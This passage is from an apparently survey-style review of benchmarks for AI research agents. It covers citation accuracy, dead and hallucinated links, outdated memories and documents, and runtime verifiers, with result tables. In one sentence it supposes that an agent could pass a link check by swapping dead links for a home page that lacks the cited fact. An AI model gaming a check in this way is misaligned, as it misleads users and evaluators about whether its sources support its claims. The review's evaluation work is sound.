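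Fabricated references also reach published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that they were still increasing in research papers when its data ended in late 2025, even though references are among the easiest things to look up.

### Correcting links while the agent writes

Rao and colleagues built their test into urlhealth, a tool that an agent can call while it works. The tool labels each link live, dead (an archived copy exists), likely hallucinated (no archived copy exists) or unknown. Three models answered 435 of the expert questions with the tool and could replace links that failed. The share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

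The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher, because between 10% and 20% of the links were still labeled "unknown". About 11% of such links were dead in the browser test, which would add one or two percentage points. The study's detailed results also list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely hallucinated, perhaps because those results include links that the model proposed and later dropped. If the "before" figures come from the search tools' long source lists, part of the fall comes from comparing those lists with finished citations.

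The tool also needs a capable agent. In a preliminary test, the small model gpt-5-nano continued for up to 14 rounds to propose links that urlhealth had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

The experiment measured whether the new links worked, but not whether the linked pages supported the statements. An agent could pass the check by replacing every dead link with the formulary's home page, which always opens but does not contain the dose.

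### Whether the source supports the statement

DeepResearch Bench includes a score for support. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each statement and its link from the report and merges repeats of the same fact from the same page. A program then fetches the text of the page, and the judge decides whether it gives enough evidence for the statement. Du and colleagues calculate two figures from these decisions:

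citation accuracy = average over tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

effective citations = total supported pairs / number of tasks

where a pair is one statement with one link. Averaging over tasks gives a report with five citations as much weight as one with 200.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search reached 93.7% citation accuracy, with 32 effective citations per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 111 effective citations per task but an accuracy of 81.4%, so a typical report also contained roughly 25 citations that failed. Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro reached only 39.4% accuracy, yet its reports scored almost the same as Claude's for overall quality (40.2 against 40.7). A report's quality score is therefore weak evidence that its citations are accurate. Du and colleagues compared the quality score with human experts' judgement, but that comparison does not cover the citation score.

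*Cited but Not Verified* separates three of the five questions. Its authors, at the consultancy PwC, had 14 models write reports with citations for 130 research queries. The evaluation works as follows:

1. A parser, an ordinary program with no language model in it, turns the report's formatting into a tree and finds the links in it. It splits the text into sentences and assigns each link to the sentence before it, along with any earlier sentences in the passage that have no link of their own.
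2. "Link Works" records whether the page opens.
3. For "Relevant Content", a model judge sees up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
4. For "Fact Check", a judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. A sentence fails if the page contradicts it, if the page lacks the information or if the judge is uncertain.

The table gives results for seven of the models, in percent.

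| Model | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's links opened 100.0% of the time, and almost all led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its sentences passed Fact Check. A nurse who only checked that a link opened to a page about the right antibiotic would notice very few of these failures.

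A failed Fact Check means that the linked page doesn't clearly back the sentence, which may still be true. The parser's rule also makes the test strict. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link at the end, the page has to back all four, even if the agent didn't mean to cite it for all of them. The rule is defensible because readers may well interpret the link the same way, but it makes the scores hard to compare with others. The deep research agents that Du and colleagues tested in 2025 had 78–90% citation accuracy. Newer models have lower Fact Check scores, but these come from a different agent setup, judge and way of matching links to sentences, so they aren't evidence that citations have got worse.

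Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agent could search. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's Fact Check score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%, an average drop of 42 percentage points. At least 92% of the links still opened at every setting, and relevance stayed as high. The team attributes the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine many pages. But a longer search may also lead an agent to write more sentences and make more specific claims, which are harder to support, so the share of supported sentences can fall even as their number rises. The experiment covered only two models, so the size of the effect in other agents is uncertain, but a support rate measured on short searches should not be assumed to hold for long ones.

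### How dead links change a support score

An evaluator who scores whether cited pages support an agent's statements has to decide how to count pages that don't open. Suppose a report contains 120 statements that need a source. The agent gives one link each for 100 of them and none for the other 20. Fifteen links are dead. Of the 85 pages that open, 68 support their statement.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Support score |
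|---|---|---|
| Only links that open | 68 / 85 | 80% |
| All links | 68 / 100 | 68% |
| All statements that need a source | 68 / 120 | 57% |

The first score overstates the share of good citations in the report by 12 points. In general, the score over all links equals the score over working links multiplied by 1 − d, where d is the share of dead links.

How a benchmark treats dead links can change a ranking. On DeepResearch Bench, Gemini's deep research agent has a citation accuracy of 81.4% and OpenAI's has 78.0%. If those scores leave out dead links, counting only the hallucinated ones as failures would lower Gemini's score to about 71% and OpenAI's to about 75%. If the scores already count dead links as failures, no correction is needed. Rao and colleagues argue that existing support scores overestimate reliability because they are calculated on the assumption that links can be opened,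 but this argument applies only where the evaluator drops dead links.

Which score to use depends on whether the reader knows that a link works. A nurse who has just received the report should expect 68% of its citations to be good. Once a link has opened, the chance that its citation is good is 80%. A deployer fitting a calibration map for citations has to make the same choice, because a map fitted only on working links will give overconfident scores to untested links.

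Counting every failed fetch as unsupported can be too harsh, because a paywall may block the evaluator's program but not a hospital with a subscription. Rao and colleagues do not count 403 errors as failures, whereas Onweller and colleagues count any blocked page as a failure, so the same report would get different link scores in the two studies.

### Where citation errors enter a report

The 57% in the table is citation recall, the share of statements needing a source whose cited sources support them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall for three open-source deep research systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. Nvidia's AI-Q scored 58.7%, MS-Agent 28.5% and TrajectoryKit 7.1%.

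Each system divides the work among several agents. Searchers extract or summarise web pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. To find out where errors arise, the method compares each sentence with the material that the agent behind it had received. A model judge looks for four types of error, in this order:

- Hallucination: the material does not fully support the sentence.
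- Uncited input reliance: the material supports it, but only with the help of passages that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited passages support the sentence, but the agent left the citation out.
- Insufficient citations: the agent gave some citations, but they do not cover everything the sentence relies on.

If a researcher's note gives the antibiotic dose with a link to the formulary, and the orchestrator copies the dose without the link, the error is an uncited output. The nurse can't check the dose, even though it is right.

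When a sentence in the final report is faulty, the method first tests the orchestrator. If the orchestrator handled its input correctly, the method next tests the agent that supplied the passage, and keeps working backward until it finds an error or reaches the original web page.

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%, but the method traced 85% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator and 15% to the researcher. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is that the method works backwards and stops at the first faulty agent, so when both made a mistake on the same sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 85% is therefore a poor estimate of how much the reports would improve if only the orchestrator were perfect.

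About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and the rest were problems with citations. For TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, hallucinations made up 95% of errors. It often attached a precise, invented statistic to a real source. Both kinds of error lower citation recall, but a hallucinated statement deserves less confidence than a badly cited one. Amani and colleagues found that between 14% and 53% of the claims in chatbot answers, depending on the system, were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite. Many statements without a good citation are therefore well founded, and a low recall score understates how much of such a report rests on evidence.

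Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 English tasks. Giving the orchestrator extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use information without citations raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the gains could partly be due to chance. The judge is also imperfect, choosing the same category as human annotators for 76% of 50 sentences.

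### Whether the source can be trusted

A citation can pass all these tests and still mislead if its source is unreliable, as a citation to the parent's forum post would. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Autonomous Research Agents*, that no current benchmark checks the whole chain from the claim through the citation and source passage to the source's reliability.

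Read strictly, the claim is consistent with the work described here, but existing work covers most of the parts separately. *Cited but Not Verified* checks whether a cited link opens, whether its content is relevant and whether it supports the statement it is cited for. Wang and colleagues' *LiveResearchBench* scores the accuracy and traceability of citations. According to Rao and colleagues, an earlier framework called CiteEval also rates the credibility of sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists relying on one source despite conflicting evidence as an agent error.

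Amani and colleagues come closest to checking the full chain. They checked whether links exist, whether the pages support the claims, and how the cited websites rank on Tranco, a list of popular sites. They treat a high rank as a sign of authority, which is doubtful because a popular site can still publish a wrong dose. Reddit and YouTube were among the sites that appeared most often in the search results of ChatGPT and Grok.

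Trustworthiness is harder to score because it needs a standard outside the source. A benchmark with known answers can partly provide one. Ding and colleagues distinguish whether a claim is true from whether its source supports it, and such a benchmark can record both. If the source supports a false claim, as with the misprinted guideline above, the source is at fault. Counting these cases would show how often an agent relies on bad sources, at least for questions with a settled answer. The count would leave out bad sources that happen to be right, and it would not separate pages that were always wrong from pages that have gone out of date.

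Grading long reports this way is still difficult. The automated checker in *DeepFact* (2026) correctly judged 83.4% of claims from deep research reports, compared with about 69% for the best earlier checker built for such reports. If a checker is right 83.4% of the time on true and false claims alike, it will mark only about 77% of claims as true in a report where 90% are true.

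## What benchmarks of temporal reliability measure

A statement can be true when someone writes it and false when someone relies on it. If the national formulary changed the antibiotic's dose last month, an agent may still give the nurse the old dose, with a link to a genuine page that supports it. Out-of-date information can mislead an agent in four ways:

- The model's learned knowledge is out of date. When Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique.
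- The retrieved source is old. An agent may find a guide to US law under which courts defer to federal agencies, a doctrine that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, use this case as an example.
- The agent's own stored memory no longer holds. In an example from Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, a user says that they cycle to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The agent may still plan a week of cycling.
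- A decision was right when the agent made it but is wrong when the user acts on it. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, describe an agent that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut that will close it.

Research on these problems began with question sets about changing facts, such as TempLAMA, StreamingQA, RealTime QA and FreshQA. They test whether an answer is correct at a given time, as long as someone keeps the answer key up to date. The 2026 benchmarks also test agents that store information and act on it later.

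### Why a recent date is not enough

A publication date shows when someone wrote a page, but not how long its content applies. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force, and a page from last week may repeat an outdated dose from an older page.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had changed. They found the questions that a model answered correctly without documents, then asked them again with one outdated document added. With the document alone, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When instructed to follow the document, the models got 66% and 75% wrong. One outdated document also overturned 74 of the 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model.

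For 50 of the cases, the team showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one from before the advice changed and one from after. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly for both current dates in all 50 cases. Large models can therefore use an end date, but they can't derive one from a publication date, so someone who knows that the advice changed has to supply it.

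A wrong date can do more harm than no date. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small Qwen3 models a current value and an outdated note. Dating the note later than the current value raised the share of answers that followed the note by 26 percentage points in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and by 56 points in the largest (8 billion). A difference of one day was enough. An agent could easily create such a note by summarising an old guideline and saving the summary under today's date.

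### STALE: memories that no longer hold

STALE has 400 scenarios, each with two remarks in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens. The later remark makes the earlier one invalid without explicitly contradicting it. Sometimes both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In other scenarios, a change in one thing affects another, as when a broken leg changes how a user commutes.

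Chao and colleagues ask three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they are:

- A direct question: does the user still commute by bicycle?
- A question with a false premise: since the user cycles every day, what would be a good maintenance plan for the bike?
- A planning question: how should the user commute this week?

A model judge marks each response right or wrong, and its marks matched human marks 95.8% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the two kinds of scenario. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems, both running on GPT-4o-mini.

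| System | Direct | False premise | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Most systems accept a false premise even when they can answer the direct question, and retrieving the newer remark doesn't prevent this. LightMem retrieved it for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still answered 99% of those incorrectly. Knock-on changes, where a change to one thing alters another, are also harder to handle than direct changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46% on knock-on changes and 64% on direct ones.

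Chao and colleagues' CUPMem decides which old memories to retire as soon as a new remark arrives. It leads overall because it rejects false premises. It scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the planning questions, which are closest to ordinary use. Part of that gap probably comes from CUPMem running on a weaker model. In tests for *TRACE* (2026), CUPMem with a Qwen model scored 75% on planning and 81% overall on a subset of the knock-on scenarios. With GPT-4o-mini, it had scored 43% and 69% on the full set.

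Some of the memory conflicts in STALE are only probable. In one scenario, a user who settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the benchmark treats the Portland memory as invalid. The user has probably moved but might be travelling. A good agent would trust the memory less without discarding it, but STALE doesn't record how confident the agent is.

### StaleBench: old and new values in one store

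*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tests whether retrieval finds the current value when an agent has stored both the old and the new one. For example, an agent might store "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later date, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". If a user asks which team Sagan rides for now, both statements match the question about equally well.

The benchmark has 892 facts from Wikidata that changed between 2010 and 2020, and the results below come from 468 of them. The first search result counts as current, stale (the right fact with an old value) or a miss (the wrong fact). Contamination@5 is the share of questions whose top five results include both a current and an outdated version of the fact.

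Ordinary similarity search put a stale value first for 53.0% of the questions. Murshed then had two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, answer using the top five search results. All results in the table are percentages.

| Memory method | Current value first | Contamination@5 | Qwen, no dates | GLM, no dates | Qwen, with dates | GLM, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
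| Similarity search, then newest first | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Match by name, keep all versions | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match by name, keep only the newest | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

Both methods that match by name return the same first result for every question, so both would get the same score if only that result counted. Without dates, however, Qwen's accuracy differs by 65.6 points between them and GLM's by 29.5, entirely because of the older versions further down the list. Sorting by date made Qwen less accurate than it was with plain similarity search. When Murshed reversed the sorted results, Qwen was more accurate than with plain search, so its answers depended heavily on where the current statement appeared in the list.

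Showing the year of each statement almost closes the gap in StaleBench, where the current value is in the list and the model only has to pick the latest year. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates have little effect, but their models saw a single old document, with nothing newer to compare it with. Dates help an agent choose between versions, but the agent can't tell from them that a newer version exists somewhere else.

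Memory products can also fail in search. Graphiti correctly marked many outdated facts as invalid, but its default search did not use the marks and put the current value first for only 34.7% of 150 questions. When Murshed changed the search to use them, the figure rose to 83.3%. StaleBench is easier than real use in one respect, because the newest statement in its main test is always correct. In practice, an agent may read an old report after a new one.

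### The marker-free rule

The wording of a memory test can give away the answer. If the old fact has a label such as "[OUTDATED]", a model can pick the current value by reading the label, even if the memory system doesn't track time. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) therefore recommends a marker-free rule. The old and new statements must differ only in the value that changed, for example a session timeout of 1800 seconds in one and 3600 in the other, and neither may contain a word like "new" or "legacy". The order in which the statements arrived is then meant to be the only clue.

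Yadav removed such a label from an earlier benchmark and reports that baseline systems' accuracy fell by up to 14 points. But the paper's appendix lists a drop of 18 points for one baseline, 14 for retrieval with a reranker, and 4 for Yadav's own product, MemStrata, which retires a stored value when a new one arrives.

On four marker-free tests, when the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value for 15–40% of questions with ordinary retrieval and at most 3% with MemStrata. The tests are small, with 20 to 30 scenarios each and one 7-billion-parameter model. They compare memory systems rather than the judgement of models, because a model that sees both values without their order can only guess. The lowest rate for ordinary retrieval, 15%, came from software versions, where the higher number is usually the newer one, so banning certain words doesn't remove every clue.

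The rule makes less sense for tests of retrieved documents. Withdrawn guidelines often carry a notice, and an agent should read it.

### Plans that lapse during a pause

A stored plan can also go out of date without any new information. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, give the example of Mary, who books a health check for May 6 and saves a note to fast beforehand. On June 5 she returns to the conversation and asks how to plan her evening. The agent should not tell her to fast or assume that she went to the appointment.

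The team kept each conversation fixed and changed only the date on a clock that the agent could consult. They collected 940 responses from five models, and a model judge recorded whether each response treated the event as still to come.

One day before the event, all 40 responses in a matched comparison correctly treated it as upcoming. Thirty days after the event, 17 of the 40 still did. Across all the responses given after the event in this setting, 42 of 92 treated it as upcoming even though the agent had read the clock. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this error in 20 of 24 cases, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21.

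Of 346 responses with visible reasoning, 342 identified the event as past in the reasoning, but 116 of these still treated it as upcoming in the final answer. A test that checks only whether an agent looks up the time would miss this error.

Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the number of such answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Stating that the event's date had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The software around an agent can easily compare the dates, so a deployer need not leave this to the model. But this fix may encourage another error. In 102 of 189 responses, the agent used words associated with a completed event, although nothing showed that the user had attended. That count comes from a keyword search that also picks up hedged wording. The conversations are synthetic, in Chinese, and all use the same follow-up question, so error rates may differ elsewhere.

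### Decisions that expire before the user acts

The restaurant was a good choice at 13:05, and better research then would not have revealed the unannounced power cut. Merimi and colleagues describe each decision using six points in time: when someone wrote the evidence, when the agent last verified it, when the agent decided, when the decision could last be changed, when the user acts, and when the outcome is known.

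Two gaps matter most. Let F be the time from verifying a fact to deciding, and D the time from deciding to acting. If the fact changes at a constant average rate r, then

P(the fact still holds when the user acts) = e^(−r(F + D)) ≤ e^(−rD)

The right-hand side is the freshness ceiling, the probability that a fact still holds when the user acts if the evidence was perfectly fresh at the time of the decision. For a fact that changes once in 30 days on average and a user who acts three days after the decision, the ceiling is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. If the evidence was already three days old at the decision, the probability falls to 0.82. A plan that depends on three such facts has a ceiling of 0.74, provided they change independently. An agent whose confidence is calibrated for the time of the decision can therefore be overconfident about whether the facts will still hold when the user acts.

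To do better, the agent has to receive later news and judge it correctly. The benchmark tests both with invented decisions and news items. In its hardest set, half of the 128 decisions should change, and some of the decisive news doesn't name the chosen option. For instance, the notice about the power cut names only a substation. The table gives the percentage of decisive news that reached the right decision and the percentage of final decisions that were correct.

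| News the model receives | Decisive news delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Items that name the chosen option | 25 | 62.5 | 57.0 | 52.3 |
| Items that match the decision's text | 62 | 78.9 | 60.2 | 55.5 |
| Items that match a list of "watch conditions" | 92 | 91.4 | 64.1 | 61.7 |
| Every item | 100 | 91.4 | 56.2 | 56.2 |
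| All related items and no others | 100 | 99.2 | 70.3 | 59.4 |

An agent that receives no new information keeps every decision, so it scores 50% in the first row because half the decisions should stand. Claude scored 62.5% in the next row by keeping that half and changing a quarter of the other half. The watch conditions are a short list, written at the time of the decision, of events that would spoil the plan. Matching news against this list works almost as well as matching it against all the background facts the agent has stored, and it lets through far fewer misleading items.

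The weaker models mostly fail on timing. Given only related news, Ministral 8B and Qwen3-235B abandoned every plan where the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept them all. An agent with weak judgement may therefore do worse with more news, as Qwen3-235B did when it saw every item.

### Whether confidence falls as information ages

Most of these tests use invented conversations or template sentences and deliberately include many changes, so they can compare systems but can't show how often an agent in ordinary use relies on outdated information. Their main scores also don't measure confidence. An agent that says it is "90% sure" of an address it saved yesterday should usually be less sure a year later, but no study appears to have measured whether agents' stated confidence falls with time.

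The closest evidence comes from Elbadry and colleagues, who used dated Wikidata records to find facts that had changed since each model's training data ended. They tested whether common signals of uncertainty could identify these facts. In six models with up to 9 billion parameters, signals from the model's output, such as token probabilities, had an average AUROC between 0.49 and 0.54, about the same as chance.

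A simple formula did better, reaching an AUROC of 0.71 on facts with at least one earlier recorded change. It uses only how often the fact has changed and how long ago the training data ended. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.80–0.93. The activations therefore contain information about which facts have probably changed, but the models' usual confidence signals barely reflect it.

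Those signals are still somewhat useful. In a simulation where the system could look up only 20% of the questions, it found 45% of the outdated answers when it chose questions by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. It found 49% using the formula and 63% using the classifier.

These were small models answering from memory, and they were not asked to state their confidence. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which does study stated confidence, excludes claims whose truth changes over time.

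A deployer can include a memory's age directly when estimating whether the memory is wrong. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this probability from several inputs, including the memory's stored confidence, age and source. One example is a 60-day-old shipping address with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The experiments measure whether the resulting decisions are safe and efficient, so they don't show how the agent's own confidence changes as a memory ages.

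An evaluator could easily test whether an agent's confidence in a stored fact falls as the fact ages, by presenting the same fact with different ages and asking for the agent's confidence each time. If a fact changes once every two years on average, the chance that it still holds is about 96% after a month and 61% after a year. An agent that reports 90% confidence both times would be slightly underconfident about the recent memory and overconfident by 29 percentage points about the old one. A benchmark that uses only fresh information would miss the larger error.

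## Scoring against known answers and checking at run time

Most of the error rates reported so far come from evaluators who had the right answer. The nurse doesn't have it, but the hospital's software can still run some tests before showing the dose. A runtime check is a test that software runs on an agent's output or planned action while the agent works, without an answer key. One example is the tool that flagged dead links in the citation experiments. Other checks test for an old date, a missing source, disagreement between repeated samples, a calculation that fails when a program repeats it, or an action that breaks a rule.

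A benchmark includes the right answers, but only for cases chosen in advance, and the child on the ward isn't one of them. A runtime check applies to the child's own case but can use only observable signs. Arthur, which sells monitoring tools for AI agents, divides its tests in the same way. Tests that need no ground truth can run on every live interaction, and the rest are used in offline experiments.

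| | Benchmark scoring | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | The right answer to each chosen question | The actual output and trajectory, plus whatever software can look up |
| Timing | Before release, and again after each change to the agent | During the task, before the user acts |
| Cost | Writing and updating the answer key, running the agent on every question | Extra lookups or model calls for every answer |
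| What it catches | Wrong answers on the chosen questions, whatever the cause | Missing sources, old dates, disagreeing samples, failed calculations, broken rules |
| How it fails | Faulty or outdated answer keys, questions unlike the real work | Wrong answers that look normal pass, and right answers that look odd get flagged |

Checking at run time is more like scoring against known answers when the software has a good reference. If it can look up the child's dose in the national formulary, it has something close to an answer key for that one statement.

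### A wrong dose that passes and a right dose that fails

Suppose the correct dose for the three-year-old is 250 mg three times a day. One agent misreads a teaching hospital's guideline, revised last month, by taking the dose from the wrong column of its table. It answers 500 mg and links to the guideline. Another agent answers 250 mg but links to an undated page that has since gone offline.

| Test | 500 mg, wrong column | 250 mg, dead link |
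|---|---|---|
| The link opens | pass | fail |
| The source has a recent date | pass | fail |
| The publisher is on an approved list | pass | pass |
| Five repeated samples agree | pass | fail |
| The daily total is correct | pass (1,500 mg) | pass (750 mg) |
| Benchmark score | wrong | right |

The samples agree on the wrong answer because every run finds the same table and makes the same mistake. A stricter check would compare the dose with the page and might detect the error, although 500 mg does appear there.

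Benchmark scoring catches the error only if the benchmark includes this question. Otherwise, the hospital gets only an average error rate.

In practice, correct answers often fail a check. The start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, for the *New York Times*. According to Search Engine Land, it ran 4,326 searches using OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports 91% accuracy with Gemini 3. However, the linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% with Gemini 2. Google says the study has "serious holes".

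On these figures, about 51% of all answers were right but unsupported. A support check that stopped every unsupported answer would stop all of these, and even if it also stopped every wrong answer, only about 15% of the answers it stopped would be wrong. The check would still be useful to a nurse who wants to verify a dose from its link, but its flag is a poor estimate of the chance that the dose is wrong.

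### Misses and false alarms

A runtime check sorts answers into flagged and passed, so it is a classifier and can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a wrong answer that passes, and a false alarm is a right answer that the check flags. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, r the share of wrong answers that the check flags (its recall), and f the share of right answers that it flags. Then

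share of flagged answers that are wrong = er / (er + (1 − e)f)

share of passed answers that are wrong = e(1 − r) / (e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The first of these is the check's precision. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a check has r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, 47% of the flagged answers are wrong, as are 2.4% of those that pass. If a better agent is wrong only 2% of the time, the same check has a precision of 14%, so six of every seven flags are false alarms, and busy staff may start to ignore them.

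Estimating r or f requires labelled cases, where someone has established which answers are wrong, so a runtime check depends on a benchmark too. Oumi's study shows this on a small scale. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported them. People then measured the accuracy of both judges by hand, and Oumi used those rates in its final estimates.

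### A verifier for chemistry and materials

Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built a runtime check and measured it on labelled cases. They gave four models 528 prompts about chemical compounds and crystals. The answers contained facts such as a molecular formula, a crystal's symmetry group, or a formation energy, which is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The verifier works in three steps:

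1. A program with fixed text rules finds each checkable claim and the substance it concerns.
2. The verifier applies the cheapest test that can settle the claim. It tests whether a formula is well formed, then looks up the substance in a database, then compares the property with a tabulated value. These tests settled 41%, 49% and 10% of the checkable claims.
3. If a claim fails, the verifier gives the model the reference value and asks it to answer again.

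Without the verifier, 22% of the molecular formulas the models gave were wrong. The error rate rose from 0% for well-known compounds to 58% for recent ones. With the verifier, the overall error rate fell to 4%, and the system needed reference data for only about a third of the answers. Most of the gain came from two models with downloadable weights. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 20% to 2%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started at 10% and 1%, and their small improvements could be due to chance.

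#### The trust score

The verifier's trust score is the share of checked claims that pass. On 484 held-out items, 81% of which were answered correctly, the score was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, reduced the ECE to 0.060 and the Brier score from 0.121 to 0.111. A constant confidence of 0.81 would have a Brier score of about 0.154, so the trust score separates right answers from wrong ones.

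On 958 items that had both a stated confidence and a trust score, the ECE was 0.139 for stated confidence and 0.093 for the trust score, with neither recalibrated. The models stated 87% confidence on average and were right 83% of the time. The recalibrated trust score's ECE of 0.060 isn't comparable with these figures, because it comes from other items and stated confidence was never recalibrated in the same way. When Polat and colleagues asked for confidence along with the answer instead of afterwards, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.108 on a set of 1,191 answers, close to the trust score's 0.111 on the held-out items before recalibration. The trust score's advantage over stated confidence may therefore be small without recalibration.

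The trust score's verifier also looks up claims in the same databases that supplied the ground truth, an advantage that a hospital may not have. The score covers only claims the verifier can check, so an answer with ten statements scores 1 if the verifier can read only one of them and that one passes.

#### Why detection is the bottleneck

The study's subtitle is "detection is the bottleneck", and a formula shows why. Let s be the share of flagged errors that the model then corrects, and b the share of wrongly flagged answers that it spoils when it answers again. The error rate after correction is

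e_after = e(1 − rs) + (1 − e)fb

For molecular formulas, e = 0.22, r = 0.82 and s = 0.97, and the last term is negligible. This gives 4.5%, close to the 4% observed. Perfect repair would lower the 4.5% only to 4.0%, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.7%.

Models corrected 80–97% of flagged errors, regardless of the kind of claim. The verifier's detection rate varied much more. It caught only 19% of wrong formation energies, so the error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the verifier caught none of the 57 correctable errors.

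Better detection doesn't help unless the check also supplies the right value. The team added a second check that flagged formation energies when repeated samples disagreed. It raised detection to about 94% where the program could read the values, but accuracy did not improve. The check also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, and it did not include a reference value. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the models tried again.

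#### How well the checks detect errors

Polat and colleagues also compared four checks on the same stored answers. Semantic entropy groups repeated samples by meaning and measures how widely the samples spread across the groups. The table gives precision and recall in percent.

| Check | Formula, precision | Formula, recall | Energy, precision | Energy, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database verifier | 51 | 92 | 55 | 31 |
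| Model judge without tools | 86 | 71 | 53 | 53 |
| Disagreement among eight samples | 40 | 85 | 36 | 67 |
| Semantic entropy | 31 | 93 | 51 | 57 |

About half of the database verifier's flags on formulas were false alarms. Its recall was also lower at run time than on stored answers, dropping from 92% to 82% for formulas and from 31% to 19% for formation energies. One reason is that a model may phrase a claim differently on another run, in a way the verifier can't parse. A deployer who tests a check only on stored answers will probably overestimate how many errors it catches in use.

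Recall can also drop sharply when the agent changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half of its formulas wrong, but the verifier caught almost none of the errors because the formulas were written with subscript characters that the program couldn't read. An update that changes only an agent's formatting could disable a check in the same way without anyone noticing.

The reference value may also be unsuitable. The verifier at first flagged 116 band gaps (an electrical property of materials), but 107 were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held computed ones, which are typically 1–2 electronvolts lower. When the team accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to 0%. A dose checker that compared milligrams per dose with a table of milligrams per day would raise false alarms for a similar reason.

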